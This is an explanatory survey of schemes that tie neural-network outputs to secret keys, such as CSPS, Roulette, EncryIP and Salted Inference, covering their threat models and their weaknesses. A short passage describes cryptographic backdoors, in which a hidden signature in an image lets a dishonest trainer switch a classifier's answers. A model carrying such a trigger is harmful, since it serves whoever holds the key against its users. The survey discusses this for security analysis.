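# Secret-Keyed Obfuscation of Neural Network Outputs

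## What is a secret-keyed output, and whom is it meant to stop?

Secret-keyed obfuscation is a family of techniques that tie a neural network's answers to a secret. Anyone who runs, relays or copies the network without that secret gets either a wrong answer or a right one in a code they cannot read. Most of the schemes protect image classifiers. They are in demand because the model, the data or the answers end up with a party that the owner or the user does not fully trust. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) points out that training a good network takes data, expertise and computing power that few people have. Running a large one takes hardware that many users lack. So companies put their models on other people's devices, and users send their data to other people's servers.

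### A classifier, a key and a table

A neural classifier takes an input, such as a photograph written as a grid of numbers, and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the answer. The network computes these scores through a series of layers. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, write a layer as Wx + b, where x is the layer's input, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of offsets. The network then applies an activation function to the result, usually ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores match the correct labels on a large collection of examples.

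A secret key is a piece of data that one party has and the others don't. It can be a string of bits, an order for shuffling pixels, a random array of numbers, or the weights of a small extra network.

*Roulette* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with two classes, cat and dog. The user's device runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. The user has retrained the device's layers so that a photograph of a cat reaches the server in a form that the server's layers classify as "dog". The server sends back "dog", and the device uses a private table to translate it to "cat". If dogs likewise come out as "cat", the server's operator has the wrong label for every picture, even though the server has done its share of the work correctly. The operator holds an encoded label, which is a class label replaced by a code that only the key holder can translate back.

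With two classes there are only two possible one-to-one tables, so an operator who suspects that one is in use guesses correctly half the time. With ten classes there are 3,628,800. The protection is weaker than that number suggests, because the table is a fixed key, a secret that stays the same over many queries, and every cat therefore gets the same code. The operator can sort a user's photographs into the right groups without knowing what any group is called, and can then identify a group by knowing the content of a single photograph in it. Li and colleagues also add random noise to the data that leaves the device. The noise makes the photographs harder to reconstruct, but the codes still have to fall into groups, or the user's own table would not work.

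### Who holds the key

This section refers to four parties. The model owner trains the model or holds the rights to it. The provider runs all or part of the model for someone else. An intermediary relays queries and answers between the provider and the user, who wants the answers. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes routers, intermediaries that give software a single address for many language-model providers. Such a router ends the user's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so the whole exchange exists in plain text on the router's machine. Ordinary web encryption does not hide the exchange from the router, because the router is one of the endpoints.

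In schemes that protect the user, the user keeps the key. The Roulette table stays on the device. *Deploying Convolutional Networks on Untrusted Platforms Using 2D Holographic Reduced Representations* (Alam, Raff and colleagues, 2022) introduced CSPS (Connectionist Symbolic Pseudo Secrets), in which the user draws a new random secret for each query, mixes it into the image, uses it again to decode the reply, and then discards it. In *Secure Machine Learning in the Cloud Using One Way Scrambling by Deconvolution* (Savransky, Mateless and Katz, 2021), an organisation scrambles its images with a network of random weights before sending them to a cloud classifier. Those weights are the key, and they never leave the organisation.

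In schemes that protect the model, by contrast, the owner hands out keys. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes KeyObf, in which the owner derives each user's key from a master key, a random value and the user's identifier. *EncryIP* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to output encoded labels and gives every authorised user a different key to decode them. *Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) encrypts every weight, so that the model works only for someone with the correct key.

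Sometimes the provider holds the key. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2021) train a classifier on images whose pixels they have shuffled, block by block, according to a key. New images must be shuffled the same way to be classified correctly. A follow-up paper, *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021), notes that this key belongs to the model's owner but must be stored wherever the model is deployed, for instance at the service provider. This is acceptable for an owner worried about theft, but it does not protect users from the provider.

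### Three aims that come apart

Papers in this area use words like "secure" and "protected" for three different aims.

- **Hiding answers from the provider.** The party that computes the answer should not be able to read it.
- **Denying a copied model to people without the key.** Lederer and colleagues describe this as making a network useless to an unauthorised user even if that user has a full and exact copy. A model with this property is a key-locked model.
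- **Integrity.** The user should have assurance that an answer is the one the intended model gave to the intended input. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, write the condition as Output = Program(Input). Their example is a user who asks a chatbot about a medical condition and receives a demand for cryptocurrency.

Hiding the output's meaning does not protect its integrity, as the cat and dog example shows. If the server's layers produce "dog" and the operator sends "cat" instead, the device looks up "cat" and reports a dog. The operator can do this without the table. *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) makes the same point about ordinary classifiers, where a provider can change the result by swapping the highest score with another one. With many classes, a secret code prevents the operator from controlling which wrong answer the user gets,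 but the operator can still cause one.

A scheme can also protect integrity without hiding the user's data. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses users who rent computing power from strangers to run a large language model and worry that the provider will secretly run a smaller, cheaper one. Its protocol checks which model the provider ran, but the provider still reads the prompt and produces the answer in plain text. A key-locked model also hides nothing from a provider who stores the key, and someone with a valid key can train an unlocked imitation on the model's correct answers.

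The aims overlap in one respect. Allen and colleagues observe that privacy needs integrity, because a confidential channel to a model is worthless if the software at the other end forwards every prompt to an insurance company.

A model can also be subverted, meaning that somebody has changed its weights or computation so that it serves a party other than its user. A keyed mechanism serves whoever holds the key, who may not be the user. Ngo and colleagues pair a classifier with a circuit that checks a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a signing key can produce. The circuit can authenticate customers, so that only people with the right key receive the classifier's predictions. It can also let a dishonest trainer switch the answer at will by hiding a valid signature in the pixels of an image. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a hidden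 vector that lets a malicious trainer manipulate the model and also lets an honest one prove who trained it.

### What the attacker does, and what the attacker has

A security claim means little without a description of the attacker. MaungMaung and Kiya define a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It helps to separate what the attacker does from what the attacker has.

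The mildest assumption about conduct is an honest-but-curious attacker, who follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. Li and colleagues assume a server of this kind. A malicious attacker may also break the protocol, for example by returning false results. Xie and colleagues assume a router operator who runs arbitrary code and rewrites traffic, but an honest provider behind the router. Comiter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dishonest provider. A "lazy" provider returns random or old results to save computing costs, while a "hard-working" one runs the network properly and then alters the output. Sun and colleagues consider a provider who substitutes a cheaper model, also to save money.

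Song and colleagues trust the owner fully. They expect authorised users to analyse the model file out of curiosity or commercial interest, but not to share their keys. They assume that outsiders may do anything but have no key. Mu and colleagues, by contrast, expect authorised users to share models, so they give each user a distinct key that lets the owner trace a leak. That seems the safer assumption for commercially licensed software. If a customer posts a key online, Song and colleagues' security argument no longer applies.

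Possessions run roughly from weak to strong, though an attacker can combine them in any way:

- **Outputs only.** The attacker sees replies and can look for patterns, such as clusters that might correspond to classes.
- **Inputs and outputs.** This is the provider's normal position, except that a keyed scheme may have scrambled the inputs.
- **Weights.** With the model file in hand the attacker can run the network without limit, take it apart or retrain it. Researchers call this white-box access, and call access through queries alone black-box access.
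- **Labelled examples.** The attacker knows the true class for some inputs and can train a separate network to decode the rest.
- **Chosen queries.** The attacker submits inputs designed to expose the key and studies what comes back.

A scheme can stop one attacker on this list and fail against the next. Ngo and colleagues' proofs for their authentication scheme cover only attackers with black-box access. An attacker who has the model file could remove the signature circuit, which sits beside the classifier, and read the classifier's scores directly. Alam and colleagues tested CSPS against attackers ranging from one who only sorts the replies into clusters to one who has everything except the secrets, including the training set, the true labels and full knowledge of the procedure.

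That strongest attacker reflects Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Methods leak through publications, former employees and reverse engineering, and a method is hard to replace, whereas a key should be easy to replace. MaungMaung and Kiya follow the principle in their tests by assuming an attacker who has stolen the model, knows the block size and the type of transformation, and owns a small part of the training data.

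### The one-time pad, and two kinds of security

Several of these designs are inspired by the one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of computing power can break. For example, a message m could be 0 for cat or 1 for dog. The sender tosses a fair coin to choose a secret bit k, then sends c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. c is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either animal, so c alone carries no information about m. The recipient, who also has k, computes c ⊕ k to recover m.

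Savransky and colleagues state the two conditions: the pad has to be as long as the message, and the sender may use it only once. If the sender uses k for two messages, an eavesdropper can compute c₁ ⊕ c₂. This cancels k and leaves m₁ ⊕ m₂, which reveals whether the two pictures show the same animal. The two-class table from the cat-and-dog example breaks the second condition because it amounts to one secret bit reused for every photograph.

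Putting a proper pad on the photograph itself is difficult because the provider has to compute with the masked picture. In a linear step, if the user adds a mask s to an input x, then W(x + s) = Wx + Ws, and a user who has worked out Ws in advance can subtract it. This subtraction can fail for ReLU, which a network applies at many successive steps. If x = 3 and s = −5, the provider computes ReLU(−2) = 0. The mask alone also gives ReLU(−5) = 0, so subtracting leaves 0 instead of the correct answer, 3.

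The designers therefore only approximate a one-time pad. CSPS uses a new secret for each query, but Alam and colleagues say that the masked image is not uniformly random, which a true pad would require it to be. Savransky and colleagues use a scrambling network far larger than the image, but they apply it to many images. The extra length does not remove the risk of reusing a key, and they offer an experimental limit on how many images one key can safely scramble instead of a proof.

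Both schemes therefore have heuristic security, which rests only on the failure of the attacks tried so far. A new attack could break either scheme at any time. Alam and colleagues give the example of InstaHide, a scheme that hid private training images by mixing them with others, which a different team broke in 2021.

Provable security means having a proof that a scheme is secure if a stated mathematical problem is hard. For Mu and colleagues' label encryption, that problem is the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, which is to distinguish gᵃᵇ from a random element, given a generator g of a suitable group and the values gᵃ and gᵇ. If this is hard, an attacker who picks two labels and receives the encryption of one can do no better than guess which it was. The proof covers only the encryption of a label and does not establish whether the trained network around it reveals the class in another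 way. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a provider compute on data without decrypting it, extends provable secrecy to the computation but makes it much slower.

The table sorts the main schemes by these distinctions. None of the schemes that hide answers from the provider is designed to detect whether the provider has altered those answers.

| Scheme | Aim | Who holds the key | Assumed attacker |
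|---|---|---|---|
| CSPS | Hide answers from the provider | User, with a fresh secret per query | Provider who studies the masked inputs and the replies |
| Roulette | Hide answers from the provider | User's device | Honest-but-curious server |
| One-way scrambling | Hide images and answers from the provider | User's organisation | Cloud provider, or a third party who analyses its outputs |
| Pixel shuffling | Deny a copied model | Owner and rightful users; sometimes stored at the provider | Thief with the model, the method and some training data |
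| Deep-Lock | Deny a copied model | Authorised user | Person with the encrypted model who may retrain it |
| EncryIP | Deny a copied model and trace leaks | Each authorised user, with a different key | Unauthorised recipient of the model, and the customer who shared it |
| KeyObf | Deny a copied model | Owner (master key) and each authorised user | Malicious outsider with the file but no key; honest-but-curious customer |
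| Signature check | Deny use without a key | Authorised user | Person with black-box access |
| CheckNet | Integrity | Model owner | "Lazy" or "hard-working" provider |
| SVIP | Integrity | User, who receives the secret from a platform | Provider who substitutes a smaller model |

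## How can a fresh secret be attached to every query?

Unlike Roulette, which uses a fixed table, CSPS uses a new secret for every query, a random array the size of the image. This makes the computation harder to arrange, because the provider's network has to compute something useful from an image mixed with an array that never appeared in training, and the user has to be able to remove the secret from the result.

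Given an ordinary classifier f and an image x, Alam and colleagues want a function g such that g(x ⊛ s) ⊛ s† ≈ f(x), where ⊛ s mixes in the secret and ⊛ s† removes it. The provider sees the reply g(x ⊛ s), which should look random. The mixing and unmixing operations come from an older method for storing symbols in lists of numbers, and g has to be trained to meet both requirements.

### Binding and unbinding

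The older method comes from *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995), which stores structured facts, such as who did what, in a single list of numbers. Each person, object and role has its own random list. To store "Mark ate the fish", Plate combined Mark's list with the list for the eater role, combined the fish's list with the list for the role of thing eaten, and added everything up. Combining two lists this way is called binding. Unbinding the eater role from the total gave a noisy list that was more similar to Mark's (a score of 0.62) than to John's (0.47) or anyone else's. Much of the noise came from the other items in the total. CSPS avoids that source of noise because it binds only one pair, the image and the secret.

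Plate's binding operation is circular convolution. For two lists of n numbers, x and s, each entry of the result b is

b_j = Σ_k s_k · x_{j−k}

where positions wrap around, so that the place before the first is the last. For example, let x = (1, 2, 0, 1) and s = (0, −1, 0, 0). The only non-zero entry of s is a −1 in the second place, so binding moves every number in x one place to the right and flips its sign. The result is (−1, −1, −2, 0). To undo this, the user binds again with the inverse, s† = (0, 0, 0, −1), which moves everything three more places to the right and flips the signs back. That returns (1, 2, 0, 1). A randomly drawn secret usually has no zeros, so every number in the bound list is a mixture of all the numbers in the original.

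The Fourier transform makes binding faster and shows where the inverse comes from. It rewrites a list as a sum of waves and gives each frequency a complex number. The number's magnitude is the strength of the wave, and its angle, or phase, is the wave's position. Circular convolution of two lists is the same as multiplying their transforms one frequency at a time:

| Frequency | x | s | b = x ⊛ s |
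|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 − i | i | 1 + i |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 + i | −i | 1 − i |

Unbinding divides each entry in the last column by the corresponding entry for s, so the inverse s† is the list whose transform is 1 divided by the transform of s. Plate notes that the direct formula requires on the order of n² steps and the Fourier method on the order of n log n, which matters when n is the number of pixels in an image.

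### Why every frequency of the secret has magnitude 1

Division is unreliable when the secret's magnitude is 0 or close to 0 at some frequency. Binding with the secret (1, 1, 0, 0) adds each number in a list to the one before it, which turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (0, 0, 0, 0). This secret has magnitude 0 at frequency 2, so no inverse can recover the original list. A random secret rarely has a magnitude of exactly 0 at any frequency, but it can come close. If the magnitude at a frequency is 0.01, unbinding multiplies any error at that frequency by 100.

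Plate knew about this problem and usually preferred an approximate inverse, which keeps the first number in place and reverses the order of the others. He also pointed out that the approximate inverse is exact for lists in which every frequency has magnitude 1. Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, turned this into a preparation step called projection, and CSPS applies it to every secret:

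π(y) = F⁻¹( F(y) / |F(y)| )

F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ its inverse. The user draws random numbers y, transforms them, divides each frequency by its magnitude so that only its phase remains, and transforms back. Unbinding then only rotates each frequency back, so it never amplifies an error. The secret in the worked example already meets the condition, since −1, i, 1 and −i all have magnitude 1.

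Projection weakens secrecy because multiplying by a number of magnitude 1 changes a frequency's phase but not its strength. In the table, x and b both have magnitudes 4, √2, 2 and √2. A provider who runs a Fourier transform on a bound image can therefore find how strong each frequency was in the original, which indicates roughly how much fine detail the picture has and in which directions its edges run. The random phases hide where anything is. As Alam and colleagues argue, infinitely many pairs of image and secret would produce the same bound image, but with projected secrets all the possible originals share the same magnitudes. A one-time pad leaves every message possible.

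The provider can also recognise repeated images. Alam and colleagues suggest recovering some of the lost accuracy by sending one image several times with different secrets and averaging the predictions. They do not expect this to weaken the scheme meaningfully, and they propose mixing the copies with other queries if it is a concern. Mixing would not stop a provider who compares magnitudes, because they are the same in every copy of the image.

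### Why a network might preserve the secret

Plate's convolution works on lists, but an image is a grid, so Alam and colleagues use a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which treats rows and columns alike. Reading a 32 × 32 image row by row into a list of 1,024 numbers would put a pixel 32 places from the neighbour directly below it and join the end of each row to the start of the next. The formulas for binding, unbinding and projection stay the same.

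They made this change to suit the network. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position, which is also a convolution. Binding therefore amounts to one more convolutional layer at the front of the network, with weights the user picks at random.

The order of convolutions does not matter. For any filter w, w ⊛ (x ⊛ s) = (w ⊛ x) ⊛ s. For example, the filter w = (1, 1, 0, 0) adds each number to the one before it. Applied to the original x, it gives (2, 3, 2, 1). Applied to the bound list, it gives (−1, −2, −3, −2), which unbinds to the same (2, 3, 2, 1). A provider could apply any number of such filters without knowing the secret, and the user would still recover the right result.

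Real networks also contain steps that break this rule, such as ReLU. The bound list (−1, −1, −2, 0) has no positive entries, so ReLU turns it into (0, 0, 0, 0), erasing the information, although it would have left the original x unchanged. Pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping one number from each small block, causes similar trouble. So the algebra does not guarantee that the secret will still be present in the output. Alam and colleagues say only that the later layers may learn to retain enough of its structure, and their evidence is that the trained system classifies images fairly well.

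They do not fully understand what the trained network does. When they plotted the outputs after unbinding, the points for most of their datasets fell into eight groups, each with a mix of classes, and they could not explain why. The cause might be the secret's signs at frequency 0, the lowest frequency, where a real-valued secret can only keep or flip the sign of the image's total brightness. A colour image has three channels, and three independent signs make eight combinations. The match could also be a coincidence.

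### Training three networks together

CSPS has a large network for the provider, a small one for the user, and a second small one that exists only during training.

The large network is a U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) introduced in *U-Net* for outlining structures in biomedical images. One half shrinks the image to capture its context, and a symmetric half expands it again to recover precise positions. Alam and colleagues chose it because it is a deep network whose output can have the same shape as its input. A 32 × 32 colour image produces a 32 × 32 array with three channels, so the secret that the user bound to the image also fits the output.

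The two small networks have the same design. For small colour photographs in ten classes, each has three rounds of convolution and pooling, which reduce the array to 2,048 numbers, followed by layers that reduce those to 1,024, then 512 and finally ten class scores. The prediction network receives the U-Net's output after the secret is removed by unbinding, and the adversarial network receives it before.

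For each labelled image x, training goes as follows:

1. Draw one random number for every value in the image and project the result to get a new secret s.
2. Bind the image to the secret: x̂ = x ⊛ s.
3. Run the U-Net on x̂ to get an output r.
4. Unbind r with s† and let the prediction network classify the result.
5. Let the adversarial network classify r directly, without the secret.
6. Compare both classifications with the correct label, add the two errors, and adjust the weights of all three networks.

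Alam and colleagues trained for up to 400 passes over each dataset. With 50,000 training images, that can mean 20 million different secrets, so the networks cannot succeed by memorising particular ones, and their weights must work for secrets in general.

### How a reversed gradient hides the class

Steps 1 to 4 would be enough to train a classifier that works on bound images, but the U-Net could still compute the class itself and write it plainly into r, where the provider could find it. The adversarial network is meant to discourage this.

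Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if the weight went up slightly. The training algorithm moves the weight in whichever direction lowers the error. It updates the adversarial network's weights this way, so that network gets better at finding the class in r. A gradient reversal layer sits between the adversarial network and the U-Net. The layer passes r forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, so the U-Net's weights move in the direction that makes the adversarial network worse.

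Suppose that slightly raising one of the U-Net's weights would lower the prediction network's error by 0.3 units and the adversarial network's error by 0.5. Ordinary training would add the two benefits and raise the weight. The reversal subtracts the second from the first, which gives -0.2, so training lowers the weight. The U-Net loses a feature that helps someone without the secret more than it helps the user, and keeps features that are useful only after unbinding.

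Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, invented the gradient reversal layer for a different purpose. They wanted classifiers trained on one kind of data, such as synthetic images, to work on another, such as real photographs. Their second network predicted which kind each example came from, and the reversed gradient removed the clues it used. Their method has a setting, λ, that controls how much this second objective counts relative to the main one, while Alam and colleagues add the two errors with equal weight.

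The two networks have to train at the same time. If the adversarial network stopped learning, the U-Net could defeat it by swapping cats and dogs as Roulette does, and anyone who discovered the swap could read the output. An adversarial network that keeps training soon learns the swap, which pushes the U-Net towards outputs with no usable pattern.

This adversarial training has two limits. The U-Net learns to hide the class from one small network, but a provider can train a larger one, or train the same one for longer after the U-Net has stopped changing. Gradient reversal also doesn't protect the bound image x̂, because the adversarial network receives only r. The provider receives both, so only binding protects x̂. Alam and colleagues tested attackers who train their own classifiers on either x̂ or r, and those attackers did much better with x̂.

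### What the provider receives

The party that wants the answers trains all three networks before involving the provider, because training uses the labels and the secrets. It then discards the adversarial network, gives the U-Net to the provider and keeps the prediction network. InstaHide, by contrast, was meant to let an untrusted party do the training, so that party had to receive the mixed images and labels.

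For each query, the client draws a fresh secret, binds the image with it, and sends the result, x̂, to the provider. The provider runs the U-Net on x̂ and returns the output, r. The client then unbinds r and runs the prediction network, so it does between a quarter and about a third of the computation. The exchange takes one round of communication, and both messages are the size of the original image.

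The provider therefore has the U-Net's weights, every bound image and every output, but not the secrets, the prediction network or the final class. It also cannot infer the number of classes from the output's shape, because r has the same dimensions regardless of how many classes the task has.

Alam and colleagues' conference slides and the code release, FutureComputing4AI's *connectionist-symbolic-pseudo-secrets* (2022), also list preventing model theft as an aim. The design only weakly supports this aim. A provider who copies the U-Net does not get a complete classifier, because the prediction network is missing. But CSPS has no key that locks the U-Net itself, so it works with any properly drawn secret, including one the thief draws. A thief with some labelled images could bind them, run the U-Net, unbind the outputs and train a replacement for the small prediction network, without having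 to train the U-Net, which is the largest part.

### What the designers recommend it for

Alam and colleagues set out to hide which task a network performs, meaning what sort of images it receives and what classes it sorts them into. They also tested how well the method protects individual answers against someone who already knows the task and has labelled training data, but they describe this protection as going beyond what they intended. A user who mainly wants to keep single answers private is therefore relying on a property the method was not designed to provide.

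They recommend CSPS where speed or battery life rules out provably secure methods, such as on mobile devices. They "emphatically stress this is not strong encryption" and advise against using it where privacy is mission-critical or someone needs provable security. They also acknowledge that there may be attacks they did not think of. They could not get the method to work on the full ImageNet, a standard benchmark of large photographs. Their largest test used Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes and images of 84 × 84 pixels.

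### Which alternatives they rejected

Alam and colleagues checked their design choices by training variants with other networks and other binding methods. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Provider's network | Binding | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Two-dimensional convolution (CSPS) | 78.21% |
| ReZero-50 | One-dimensional convolution | 57.80% |
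| ReZero-50 | Improved VTB | 54.19% |
| ReZero-50 | One-dimensional convolution along a Hilbert curve | 53.81% |
| ResNet-50 | One-dimensional convolution | 53.52% |
| ReZero-50 | VTB | 52.21% |
| ResNet-50 | One-dimensional convolution along a Hilbert curve | 50.87% |
| ReZero-50 | Two-dimensional convolution | 49.32% |

ResNet-50 and ReZero-50 are 50-layer image networks whose output is smaller than their input. The secret is too large for that output, so another two-layer network has to compress the secret before unbinding. VTB, or vector-derived transformation binding, mixes data and secret by matrix multiplication instead of convolution, and the improved version uses secrets that make unbinding exact. A Hilbert curve is a winding path through all the pixels that keeps most neighbours close, so a one-dimensional list of pixels in that order can retain some of the image's layout.

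Alam and colleagues conclude that the combination of U-Net and two-dimensional binding is critical. The table is much stronger evidence for the U-Net than for the binding. None of the alternatives used a U-Net, so the table does not show how a U-Net would perform with one-dimensional binding. With ReZero-50, two-dimensional binding scored more than eight points lower than one-dimensional binding. The table also has no variant without the adversarial network, so it does not show how much gradient reversal lowers accuracy or improves secrecy.

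In *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture*, Alam, Oberle and colleagues (2024) later reran CSPS with the original U-Net architecture and several other binding operations. VTB reached 74.22% on CIFAR-10, against 52.21% with ReZero-50 in the earlier test, which suggests that the U-Net accounts for most of the advantage on this dataset. The choice of binding still matters on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where VTB reached only 19.59%, against 88.44% for two-dimensional convolution.

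The best results came from HLB, the paper's new binding operation, which multiplies each value in the image by the matching value in the secret and unbinds by division. HLB beat two-dimensional convolution on all five datasets, with 83.81% against 78.21% on CIFAR-10 and 59.48% against 40.99% on Mini-ImageNet. But HLB leaked more than convolution on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Clusters in the U-Net's outputs matched the true digits with a score of up to 18.44%, where 0% is chance, against 1.51% for convolution. The paper calls this a reminder that the security of CSPS is heuristic.

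HLB also has a weakness that this kind of clustering test can miss. To avoid dividing by numbers near zero, it draws the secret's values close to +μ or −μ, where μ is a constant. Each value in the bound image is then roughly μ times the original, with a random sign. If the pixel values are all zero or above, as in an ordinary image file, a provider can ignore the signs and see a slightly noisy copy of the picture.

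## How can a network be trained to give encoded labels?

An encoded label looks like an ordinary answer, unlike the output of CSPS, which is an array that should look like noise. Roulette builds the code into the layers that run before the provider's layers. One-way scrambling sends the provider a garbled image and trains a small network to interpret the reply. EncryIP encrypts the labels in the training data.

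### Retraining the user's half of the network

Roulette starts from a classifier already trained on public data. The server keeps the back layers and never changes them. The user designs new front layers, which can have any structure as long as their output size matches the input size of the back layers. One server can therefore serve many users with different keys, and each user can adapt the front layers to their own pictures.

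The key is a random permutation φ of the classes in which no class keeps its own name, known as a derangement. With five classes, φ might send 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 0 and 4 to 1. The device draws φ once, before training, and then repeats these steps:

1. The device blanks out a random share of the pixels, runs its front layers, adds noise and sends the resulting array to the server.
2. The server runs the frozen back layers and returns the class scores.
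3. The device compares the scores with the encoded label φ(y) instead of the true label y.
4. The server passes the error back through its layers without changing them, and the device uses the result to adjust the front layers.

After enough rounds of training, a picture of class 0 produces an array that the back layers classify as class 2, and the device translates that label back to class 0.

The error has a second part, the distance loss. Retrained front layers might produce arrays unlike those the original front layers produced, and the differences could reveal φ. The device therefore trains another network, a discriminator, to tell the two kinds of array apart, and trains the front layers to make the discriminator fail. Li and colleagues chose this method because they found no suitable explicit formula for the distance between such large arrays.

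They gave each user about a tenth of a standard dataset and compared Roulette with the unprotected classifier and with a model small enough to run entirely on the device:

| Dataset | Unprotected classifier | Roulette | Small model on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 digits) | 99.05% | 94.32% | 96.71% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 80.40% | 71.46% | 32.17% |
| EMNIST (47 digits and letters) | 89.19% | 82.84% | 31.19% |
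| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 65.41% | 57.46% | 6.21% |

On MNIST the user would do better without the server. On the harder tasks the server's layers are worth a great deal.

### What Roulette's noise protects

The device scales its array down so that no entry exceeds a bound B, then adds random noise whose typical size is 2B/ε. This noise guarantees differential privacy, which means that a small change in the input can alter the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

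Li and colleagues used ε = 20 for MNIST and ε = 100 for CIFAR-10 when they tested whether an attacker could reconstruct the pictures. At ε = 20 the factor is about 485 million, which hardly limits anything. They acknowledge that values above 20 may be meaningless, and offer a theorem that lowers the figure to

ln[(1 − η)e^(ε/Ξ) + η]

where η is the share of blanked-out pixels and Ξ measures how steeply the layers after the noise respond to their input. Blanking out a tenth of the pixels barely helps: with Ξ = 1, it lowers 20 to about 19.9. Dividing by Ξ looks unsound. If the later layers simply multiply everything by ten, they enlarge the signal and the noise equally, so the picture is no better hidden, yet the formula divides ε by ten.

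The noise made reconstruction harder in practice. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, images reconstructed from CIFAR-10 arrays scored 0.43 without protection and 0.10 with Roulette. Adding the same noise without retraining gave a score of 0.13 but cut accuracy to 11%, close to chance, so the classifier needs retraining to stay usable.

None of this hides the class, a problem Li and colleagues analyse separately. They prove that finding an input to match a given array is computationally hard for an attacker who has the front layers but does not know what kind of pictures the user has. The proof uses a specially constructed two-layer network, so it gives little evidence about the networks that training produces. They concede that an attacker with both the front layers and similar data could easily work out the classes.

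Li and colleagues tested an attacker who has similar data but not the front layers. This attacker trains a substitute front network for every possible derangement, then trains another network to recognise which derangement the user's arrays match. To make the attack feasible, they merged the ten classes into three, which leaves two derangements and a chance level of 50%. The attack scored 49.22% when the server had MNIST digits and the user had photographed house numbers. Li and colleagues report a high risk of disclosure when the two parties' data were similar.

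### Reading a fixed code without searching for it

With more classes, Roulette relies on the large number of derangements. Ten classes allow 1,334,961, far too many for an attacker who has to train a network for each. But a fixed permutation is a simple substitution cipher, and an attacker can break it without trying the keys one by one.

One way for the server's operator to decode the labels is to count how often each code appears. Suppose a clinic sends skin photographs to the server, and 80% show harmless moles, 15% eczema and 5% melanoma. After a few hundred queries, the operator has seen one code about 80% of the time, another about 15% and the third about 5%. Anyone who knows roughly how common the conditions are can match each code to its condition. This weakness doesn't show up on standard test sets such as CIFAR-10 because their classes are equally common.

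The operator can start counting during training. To pass the error back in step 4, the server needs the error's gradient with respect to the scores, and this gradient is negative only at the encoded label. *UnSplit* (2021) uses gradients to infer labels in ordinary split learning, where a client and a server train one network together. A server that followed the protocol inferred the labels with perfect accuracy when the client's final part was a single layer. In Roulette the server would obtain codes instead of true labels, but it could still learn from them how common each class is. Li and colleagues consider the server's access to the codes harmless, since a class number means nothing without the picture it belongs to.

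Counting fails when all classes are equally common, but the operator can still identify codes from pictures whose content is known, for instance by walking a dog past a user's doorbell camera. Examples from nine classes are enough to work out a ten-class table, because the remaining code must belong to the remaining class. Roulette is right about 71% of the time on CIFAR-10, so a single example could give the wrong code, but a majority vote over a handful of examples per class would normally be enough. Li and colleagues tested neither attack.

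The rule that no class keeps its own name also helps the attacker, since every reply rules out one class. With only two classes, such as cat and dog, the labels must be swapped, so an operator who knows that the user runs Roulette can decode every reply.

### A new permutation for every query

Changing Roulette's table means retraining the front layers. Malekzadeh and Kawsar (2023), in *Salted Inference*, instead train one network that works with many tables. The device draws a random number s, called a salt, for each query and feeds it into an early layer along with the picture. During training, the correct answer for class y and salt s is

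(y + s) mod K

where K is the number of classes and "mod K" means the remainder after dividing by K. With ten classes, class 3 and salt 9 give code 2. The device subtracts the salt to recover the class.

If s is uniformly random, this is a one-time pad for the label alone, so counting codes reveals nothing about the labels. A labelled example exposes only the salt of that one query. Ten salts are enough for ten classes. Malekzadeh and Kawsar tested networks on CIFAR-10 and on wearable-sensor readings from 13 activity classes, and the networks lost around 1% to 3% in accuracy.

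The weak point is the array that the device sends. The front layers compute it from both the picture and the salt, and it must contain enough information about both for the server's layers to produce the right code. Malekzadeh and Kawsar acknowledge that a curious server could try to recover the salt from the array, but they assume in their threat model that it does not try, and they leave a defence to future work. The risk is greatest when the provider trained the network, which they say is the usual arrangement. That provider has a copy of the front layers, so it can feed in its own pictures with known salts and train a salt detector on as many examples as it likes.

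Permuting the scores also leaves their values visible. A reply of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% shows how confident the classifier is, whatever the order. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) uses the same property to attack schemes that permute a layer's outputs to hide a model's weights from its users.

### Scrambling the picture and interpreting the scores

Roulette and Salted Inference both need a server that will run half a network. Savransky and colleagues' method works with an ordinary cloud classifier, whose provider need not know that the method is in use. An encoder, which is a standard image network without its last layer, condenses the picture into 2,048 numbers. A second network with random, untrained weights expands those numbers into a new 256 × 256 colour image that looks meaningless to a person. The cloud classifies this image, and a small local network uses the cloud's scores and the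 encoder's 2,048 numbers to predict the class of the original picture.

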